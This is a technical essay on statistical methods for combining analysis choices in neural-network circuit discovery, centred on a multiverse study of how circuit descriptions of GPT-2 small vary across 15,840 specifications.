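The parameter being averaged must also mean the same thing in every model. Suppose a treatment raises a score by 1 point for boys and 3 points for girls, with equal numbers of each. A regression with a single effect for everyone estimates about 2, the average effect. If a regression lets the effect differ and uses boys as the reference group, its main coefficient is 1, the effect for boys. Averaging the two coefficients would mix the average effect with the effect for boys. Semken and Rossell avoid this by coding the groups so that the coefficient is the average effect in both regressions.

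Finally, each weight is the probability that a model is the true one, which requires one of the candidates to be true. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) points out that if none is, averaging still ends up selecting one model as the data grow. Weight can concentrate on one model even in ordinary samples. Okubo describes a sociology debate over weighting specifications by fit, in which Young objected that one model received 94% of the weight in his opponent Slez's own example. Large prompt sets are likely to produce similarly lopsided weights in interpretability research.

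### Which interpretability choices qualify?

Bayesian model averaging can combine regressions with different **control variables** if the outcome is a fixed set of stored effects. In the name-order example, the regressions could control for sentence length, how common the names are, or both. They all predict the same 500 effects, and the coefficient for name order can keep its meaning. The regressions also need to allow for correlation between sentences from the same template, since otherwise the likelihoods would overstate the evidence. Averaging the regressions doesn't address whether the researcher should have measured the effects by zero or resample ablation.

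Bayesian model averaging can also apply to rival measures if they enter the model as predictors. *Which Text Matters* (Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues, 2026) starts from 45 measures of the language in 224 European Central Bank press conferences, including several tone scores, and tests which of them track professional forecasts of inflation. Because the forecasts stayed the same whichever measures were used, a Bayesian model could compare the measures directly. It selected one general-purpose sentiment score and one score for the bank's policy stance, and excluded two widely used alternatives. An interpretability researcher could likewise test which of several quick importance scores best predicts the measured effects of ablating attention heads, but this wouldn't combine the scores into one estimate of a head's importance.

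**The type of ablation** doesn't qualify, because zero, mean and resample ablation each produce their own set of effects. A researcher could fit a normal distribution to each set and compare the likelihoods, but this would favor the ablation with the least variable effects. If the standard deviation were 0.4 for mean ablation and 0.5 for resample ablation, 500 sentences would give a BIC difference of about 223, and mean ablation would get almost all the weight. Less variable effects don't show that mean ablation answers the researcher's question better. The type of corrupted sentence doesn't qualify for the same reason.

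**The metric** has both this problem and the problem of units. A logit difference and a probability are different outcomes, so their likelihoods can't be compared.

**The prompt set** determines which observations exist. A statistical model can include the differences between two prompt sets, but no likelihood can show which set is the correct one to study.

**The threshold** applies after the scores are estimated. Méloux and colleagues treat it as part of a selection rule that researchers apply to those scores. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 make no predictions about the data, so the data can't favour either.

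This explains why existing tools average over so few analysis choices. According to Okubo, RobustiPy, a Python package for multiverse analysis, also averages only over models that differ in their control variables.

### Stacking

Another way to choose weights is by how well the combined models predict. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose non-negative weights w_k that add up to 1 and maximise

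(1/n) Σ_i ln [ Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) ]

where y_−i is all the data except observation i. Each observation therefore tests predictions that didn't use it.

Their main illustration has data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4. The eight candidate models have the correct variance, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so none is true. As data accumulate, model averaging increasingly favours the model with a mean of 3. The typical odds for that model over the one with a mean of 4 rise from about 4.5 to 1 after 15 observations to nearly 500 million to 1 after 200. Stacking keeps a combination of models, which predicts new data better in moderate and large samples. Adding copies of the model with a mean of 4 shifts the model-averaging weights towards it, but doesn't change the stacked prediction.

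Stacking also depends less than Bayesian model averaging on the priors for parameters within each model. Yao and colleagues consider a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its normal prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 hardly affects the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by about 100.

Stacking suits interpretability when several probes predict the same labels from a network's activations. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, describes a version in which the weights vary with the input, so one probe could count for more on short sentences and another on long ones. However, a stacking weight is not the probability that a model is right, and it wouldn't show which probe reads the information that the network uses. A regression that leaves out a confounder may also predict well, so stacking doesn't produce a causal estimate.

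An analyst can use predictive checks without averaging. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) describes a method that starts with a multiverse of Bayesian models and removes those that fail the checks. This suits an analyst who can recognise bad models but has no basis for choosing exact weights for the rest.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, like the earlier one for families of sentence templates, doesn't assume that one specification is true. With a single family, it simplifies to

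estimate_s = θ_s + error_s, with θ_s ~ N(μ, τ²)

where θ_s is the true effect under specification s. The model estimates the average μ and the spread τ of these effects, and pulls each estimate towards μ. The share of the distance from μ that an estimate keeps is τ²/(τ² + se²), where se is its standard error. Suppose μ is 0.20, τ is 0.10, and one sentence template has an estimate of 0.50. If its standard error is 0.10, the pooled estimate is 0.35. If the standard error is 0.05, it is 0.44, because a more precise estimate needs less correction.

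This formula treats μ and τ as known. It also assumes independent errors, so it needs adjusting when specifications share sentences. Pooling suits exchangeable templates, but zero, mean and resample ablation measure different effects, and pooling would pull the estimate of each towards the other two.

When a choice is a matter of degree, the researcher can often build one larger model instead of averaging several small ones, and Yao recommends doing so where possible. For example, someone who corrupts names with noise at nine strengths could model the effect as a smooth curve over noise strength. This would show how the effect changes as the noise gets stronger, which an average over nine arbitrary strengths would hide.

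Hierarchical models can also allow different units to follow different models. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) discusses this approach for experiments on several people. A study of networks trained from different initial weights could use the approach to estimate what proportion of the networks rely on each of two mechanisms, if each mechanism implies testable predictions about the same measurements.

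### Weights chosen by experts

Where no likelihood can rank the options, researchers can still state their own weights. Okubo shows how to do this for disputed control variables. The analyst writes down each plausible causal account as a graph, finds the sets of controls that are valid under it, and gives each account a weight. The variance of the estimates then splits into two parts:

total variance = Σ w_g v_g + Σ w_g (m_g − m)²

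Here w_g is the weight of account g, m_g and v_g are the mean and variance of its estimates, and m is the overall weighted mean. The first part measures disagreement within the causal accounts, and the second measures disagreement between them.

For example, economists and sociologists disagree about whether to control for occupation when they estimate how much union membership raises wages. Occupation may influence who joins a union, or joining may influence a person's occupation. When Okubo pooled all the specifications, a fifth of the estimates were negative. But under each of six causal accounts, the valid specifications gave a positive and statistically significant average. Under a seventh account, no available set of controls was valid. Reporting the results separately for each account was more informative than any single average.

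Sampling error also makes the accounts' means differ, so the second part of the variance doesn't measure only real disagreement. In one of Okubo's simulations, the accounts didn't really disagree, but this part still made up a median of 49% of the variance. Okubo therefore recommends examining the differences between the accounts together with their sampling uncertainty.

For ablation methods, stated weights can instead express how much each measured effect matters for a decision. They can't be probabilities that zero or resample ablation is correct, since both can correctly measure different effects. Suppose zero ablation gives 0.40 and resample ablation gives 0.20, in the same units. An engineer deciding whether to delete a head might put all the weight on zero ablation, because deletion sets the head's output to zero. Someone who cares about both effects could vary the weight on zero ablation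 from 30% to 70% and report combined scores from 0.26 to 0.34.

Saraceno and Calcagnì also allow weights in their barycentre, and warn against confusing the result with a posterior distribution over specifications.

### Can there be a posterior distribution over circuits?

A researcher might prefer to treat the circuit itself as the unknown, which requires a prior over circuits and a likelihood. One possible likelihood is the probability each circuit assigns to next words sampled from the full network. If two circuits' outputs have KL divergences of 0.01 and 0.02 from the full network's output, 500 prompts typically give odds of e⁵, or about 150 to 1, in favor of the first circuit, and 5,000 prompts give odds of e⁵⁰ to 1.

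But the full network has a divergence of zero, so with enough prompts it would get more weight than every circuit that isn't exact. A prior in favour of small circuits could counteract this, but which circuit got the most weight would then depend on the strength of the prior and the number of prompts the researcher chose to run.

Several circuits may also be equally good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* constructs a network in which either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. If the researcher looks only at ordinary outputs and prefers small circuits, A alone and B alone tie, and a prior that treats them alike gives each a probability of one half. Both components are present and work, so this is not the probability that A matters. Forcing each component to a particular value and checking the output breaks the tie, because only the circuit containing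 both then matches the network.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that such ties are common because a large network has so many possible sets of connections that quite different sets can produce nearly the same output. It also proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for one task. More data would not make a posterior concentrate on one of these circuits if their outputs were the same.

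Among 2026 papers, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) comes closest to producing a distribution over circuits. It starts from an attribution graph, a map of how strongly a network's learned features influence one another on a single prompt. It then prunes the graph under several specifications, each a combination of thresholds, and records the share of the pruned circuits that contain each connection. The main experiment used nine specifications on Google's Gemma-2-2B, and pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.33. The connections present in every circuit form the "consensus". On 20 prompts, patching the features in the consensus had 57% of the effect of patching the features found in any of the circuits, compared with 20% for the same number of random features.

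Parekh compares these shares to the inclusion probabilities of Bayesian model averaging, but says they are not a posterior. The shares depend on the list of thresholds. A connection that survives three of five threshold combinations has a share of 0.6. Adding five stricter combinations that all remove it would halve its share to 0.3 without any new evidence about the network. The consensus is still useful as a list of connections that don't depend on the choice among those thresholds.

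*Certified Circuits* (2026) runs a fixed discovery algorithm on random subsets of the data to give provable guarantees that a circuit is stable. This addresses how the circuit depends on the sample of data, but not how it depends on the choice of method.

A distribution over circuits has a clear meaning if it comes from uncertainty about the effects. The researcher fixes the ablation, metric and type of prompt, and estimates a posterior for the average effect of every connection. She draws from this posterior many times and applies the selection rule to each draw. Suppose a connection has an estimated effect of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, and the rule keeps connections with effects above 0.10. With a flat prior, this connection is in the circuit in about 84% of the draws. Raising the threshold to 0.15 lowers this to about 7%, although the evidence about the connection is the same.

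## What did a grid of 15,840 circuit-discovery specifications show?

Mahale's multiverse of circuits started from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents that describe, among other things, the system's general logic. A provider could base that description on a circuit. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description if they chose different but defensible settings.

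For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, two specifications drawn at random led to different descriptions 73% of the time. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how many connections the circuits contain, and circuit size also distorts several of the study's other results.

### From settings to a statement

Mahale published the analysis plan before the main runs, and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. A specification produces a statement in three steps:

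1. A discovery algorithm scores the network's 32,491 connections, using one combination of objective, ablation, corrupted sentence, prompt style and seed. There were 1,320 of these runs.
2. One of four metrics and one of three thresholds determine how many connections to keep, from 10 to 10,000. Each run therefore serves 4 × 3 = 12 specifications, which gives 15,840 in total.
3. A fixed program turns the circuit into a statement about which layers dominate it and how large it is.

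Mahale didn't use a language model for the last step, because its wording could vary even when the circuit stayed the same.

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit. Their statements were distributed like this:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The most common of the nine possible statements appears in 41% of the specifications (the modal share). Two specifications chosen at random give different statements 73% of the time (the flip rate), and the maximum possible with nine statements is 89%. The two most common statements place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the network.

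Mahale proposed that a statement is fit to file only if the modal share reaches a preset threshold, and tried thresholds of 95%, 90% and 80%. The statements failed at all three, as did five other versions that varied the level of detail and the intended reader. The simplest version, meant for a person affected by the system's decision, allowed only two possible statements but still had a flip rate of 0.40. Regrouping the circuits by size kept the main flip rate between 0.70 and 0.77, while leaving size out of the statement lowered it to 0.57.

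These figures describe analysts who pick settings at random. Real analysts often keep the software's defaults, so they might agree more often. Some pairs of conflicting statements could also both be correct, because zero and resample ablation measure different effects. But that wouldn't help someone reading a filed statement that doesn't mention the ablation.

### Why there is no p-value

Because the specifications aren't an independent sample, Mahale's plan used practical thresholds instead of p-values. For example, it counted the statements as unstable only if the whole 95% interval for the flip rate was above 0.20.

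The interval runs from 0.725 to 0.738. It comes from resampling the specifications, so it doesn't measure how much the flip rate would change with another model or task.

### Half the specifications found nothing

For 8,279 specifications, or 52.3%, no circuit passed the threshold. The failure rate depended heavily on the metric:

| Metric | Circuits found, out of 3,960 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
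| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness measures, roughly, how much the output changes when the circuit is removed, while sufficiency measures how well the circuit preserves the output by itself. Mahale knew from a small trial that failures would be uneven, disclosed this in the plan and kept the rule. Keeping the rule prevented adjusting it to suit the results, but left a pool dominated by comprehensiveness.

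The flip rate of 0.73 excludes specifications that produce no circuit and so lead to none of the nine statements. If "no circuit" counts as a tenth outcome, it is the most common, with a share of 52%, and the flip rate falls to 0.67. The rate is lower only because in so many pairs of specifications, neither produces a circuit. Two specifications drawn at random from the 15,840 both produce a circuit and lead to the same statement only about 6% of the time.

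### Circuit size is a result

Circuit size in this grid is a result of the analysis rather than a direct setting, and it has a large effect on the statement. The flip rate is 0.27 for the roughly 21% of circuit pairs that have the same size, and Mahale's figures imply a rate of about 0.85 for the other pairs.

Some of this is unavoidable because the statement includes a size class, but size also affects which layers appear to dominate. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections lead to the same statement, "early layers, distributed", and they make up 87% of the circuits that do. A circuit with 10,000 connections contains almost a third of the network, so saying that it sits in the early layers isn't very informative. If the program counts heads and other components, which layers appear to dominate in a circuit that touches all of them could even depend on how the program breaks ties.

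Mahale compared the circuits with random ones by replacing each circuit with a random set of the same number of connections, and repeating this for the whole grid 1,000 times. Pooled over all sizes, the discovered circuits were less stable than the random ones, with a flip rate of 0.73 compared with 0.68. Among circuits of equal size, they were more stable, with 0.27 compared with 0.42. The breakdown explains the reversal:

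| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

A random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 heads and feed-forward blocks in the network, so it always leads to the same statement. The resulting agreement among random circuits of 1,000 and 10,000 connections lowers their pooled flip rate without showing that they locate anything. The discovered circuits are more stable than the random ones at every size up to 200 connections, where random circuits can still disagree. This is good evidence that discovery does better than random selection.

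The average flip rate of 0.27 for circuits of equal size is low partly because about 40% of the pairs come from circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which have a flip rate of zero. Without them, the rate is about 0.45, compared with 0.70 for random circuits. Controlling for size therefore removes much of the instability, but less than the drop from 0.73 to 0.27 suggests.

The figure of 0.27 is also not a prediction of what would happen if a regulator prescribed a size. The 199 specifications with 200 connections are those whose metric and threshold happened to select that number. If the prescribed size were 200, all 1,320 discovery runs would produce a circuit with 200 connections, including the runs that now give 10 or 10,000. Those circuits could disagree more or less than the 199 do. Checking this would take little extra computation, because each run has already scored every connection.

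Size matters even more for the overlap between circuits. The mean Jaccard overlap is 0.14 and the median is 0.04, which Mahale describes as nearly disjoint. But the overlap between a circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can't exceed 10/10,000 = 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains all ten. In about 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap can't exceed 0.04. A median of 0.04 is therefore close to what we would see if the smaller circuit in every pair lay entirely inside the larger one. The overlap between circuits of equal size would be a much better measure of whether discovery selects different connections.

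### Which choice would a regulator standardise?

Mahale fixed each choice in turn and recalculated the flip rate:

| Choice fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corrupted sentence | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt style | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Seed | 0.731 | 0.001 |

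In a balanced grid, dividing these reductions by the original flip rate would give approximate first-order shares. Here the results add up to only about 35%, so interactions probably cause most of the disagreement, although this estimate is rough because the failures were uneven. No single rule about settings would make the statements stable.

The results for circuit size look quite different. A decomposition of the variance in log size attributes 78.8% to the interaction between ablation and corrupted sentence, 4.4% to ablation alone, 4.1% to the threshold and 0.7% to the metric, with 11.5% left over. Mahale concludes that a standards body guided by this decomposition would standardise the ablation, which would barely improve the statements.

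But the 78.8% share belongs to the combination of ablation and corrupted sentence. Fixing the ablation alone leaves most of that variation in place, so the small reduction of 0.030 isn't surprising. The relevant test would fix both choices. Since size strongly affects the statement, fixing both might lower the flip rate by much more than fixing either one.

The metric's effect on the statement, the largest of any choice, is harder to explain. The metric affects how many connections are kept but not their scores, so it can affect the statement only through size, and it explains less than 1% of the variance in size. The uneven failures are a likely reason. If logit difference finds a circuit only under certain combinations of ablation and corrupted sentence, keeping only the logit-difference specifications also removes the other combinations. The variance decomposition adjusts for the combination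 but the flip rate doesn't, so some of the 0.138 reduction in the flip rate may come from a change in which specifications are left. The remaining flip rate of 0.594 also describes mainly one metric, because comprehensiveness supplies 77% of the pairs that share a metric.

### Do seeds really matter so little?

The reduction of 0.0009 from fixing the seed is a first-order share, so it does not measure how often a single specification produces a different statement when the prompts change. It therefore does not fully support Mahale's claim that random seeds are not the problem.

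Suppose each specification is run with five seeds, and each run leads to either statement A or statement B. In one case, half the specifications always give A and the other half always give B. In another, every run gives A or B at random with equal probability. The overall flip rate is about 0.5 in both cases, and fixing the seed hardly changes it. But two runs that differ only in their seed never disagree in the first case, and disagree half the time in the second.

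The flip rate between runs that differ only in their seed would settle the question. Mahale's saved results are enough to calculate it by grouping the specifications that agree on every other choice. The calculation should also count cases in which a specification finds a circuit with one seed but none with another. As of early December 2026, no revision with this flip rate seemed to have appeared.

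The published variance decomposition only loosely limits how much seeds affect individual specifications. The 11.5% of variance left over includes this effect along with other interactions, and the total doesn't show how much is due to seeds. Given the spread of circuit sizes, the leftover variance corresponds to a typical difference in size of a factor of nearly three, which is enough to move some circuits into another size class.

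Changing the prompts can change the circuit, as Méloux and colleagues found when they reran circuit discovery on resampled prompts. This is compatible with Mahale's 0.0009, which would be small whether or not the circuits varied. Prompt samples could also have a large effect on the list of connections but a small effect on the statements. For example, two circuits of 200 connections that share 160 belong to the same size class, and their dominant layers may well be the same too.

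*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) gives a more direct measurement by repeating circuit extraction on models trained by reinforcement learning and changing only the extraction seed. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but a random baseline gave 0.75 to 0.77 for the sparser models. Agreement between the rankings of the connections was more clearly above chance.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

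A different objection is that the circuits may differ while the computation stays the same. Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. In their copying task, they extracted one circuit from each of three separate samples of prompts with equally common words. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three. Yet across the five models they tested, circuits were almost exactly as accurate on the other samples as on their own.

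They also took a model's internal state at the point of prediction for one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt, whose words came from a different frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. If this applies to Mahale's grid, the flip rate may mostly reflect which of many equivalent circuits the algorithm happened to select.

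Mahale replies that equivalent circuits should get the same prompts right. To check this, the study uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The circuits agreed on 60.3% of verdicts. Given how often each circuit was right, chance alone would produce about 59.7% agreement, so κ = (0.603 − 0.597)/(1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015. Kappa was below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

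Makou and colleagues found much the same thing, which weakens this reply. Kappa was near zero for their circuits from the same frequency band, although these circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts. Accurate circuits make few errors, and if those errors fall on different prompts, kappa will be low even when the circuits share a mechanism. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts must agree on at least 90% of them, so kappa depends entirely on the few remaining prompts.

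Small circuits have a different problem. In Mahale's grid, accuracy rises with circuit size from 0.51 to 0.95. If a correct answer means preferring "Mary" to "John", guessing would give 0.50, so the smallest circuits hardly perform the task. A third of the circuits have only 10 connections. Low agreement between circuits that are close to guessing doesn't show that they use different mechanisms, because they may not contain a working mechanism.

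The discovery method may contribute to this. Mahale used algorithms that estimate each connection's effect from gradients. Makou and colleagues tested one such algorithm, and its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in their four larger models. Circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99% when found by a slower algorithm that removes connections one at a time. That study used other models and another task, so its figures don't apply to GPT-2 small, but they are a reason to check that a circuit works before comparing it with others.

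The evidence for phantom specialization is also inconclusive, because Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and varied the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale also varied the ablation, the corrupted sentence and the algorithm's objective. Circuits found under different ablations may really capture different effects. A fairer test would keep only circuits that perform the task well, then check whether the connections found under one specification also help under another. Such a test distinguished the two mechanisms that Makou and colleagues trained small models to use. The circuits' accuracy fell from 0.999 on prompts for their own mechanism to 0.58 on prompts that required the other.

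But Mahale's practical conclusion doesn't depend on kappa. The study starts from the earlier finding by Méloux and colleagues that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. If the circuits in the grid are all equally good, a provider could file "early layers" or "late layers" and defend either with a working circuit. The filed statement would then be arbitrary even if the network's computation were stable. Phantom specialization would explain the disagreement, but it wouldn't make the statements more useful.

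Mahale also predicted that statements would disagree more than the circuits' answers do, and the pooled results support this, with disagreement rates of 73% for statements and 40% for answers. But most of this difference again came from circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the difference fell below the planned threshold of 10 percentage points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those the answers disagreed more than the statements. With 10 connections, for instance, the statements differed in 45% of pairs and the answers in 48%.

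### The planned replication

These results come from one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family, with 924 discovery runs and three seeds instead of five. The plan sets out what would count as a successful replication. Apparently, no results had been published by early December 2026.

The two models may not solve the task in the same way. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for indirect object identification, and that Pythia models use a different one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tested this without describing either algorithm. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, then checked whether the internal representations of one model's variants could be told apart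 from those of another model. The score is close to 1 if the representations can't be told apart and close to 0 if they can. It averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

A replication on Pythia-160m can therefore test whether the instability extends to another model, but it shouldn't be expected to produce the same most common statement. A much lower flip rate might be due to a different mechanism, a different architecture, or the analytic choices.

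The score doesn't provide an easy way to decide whether Mahale's circuits are equivalent, either. Sun and Toneva assume that altering components outside a circuit leaves the mechanism unchanged. That requires starting with a trustworthy circuit, but different specifications in Mahale's grid yield different circuits.
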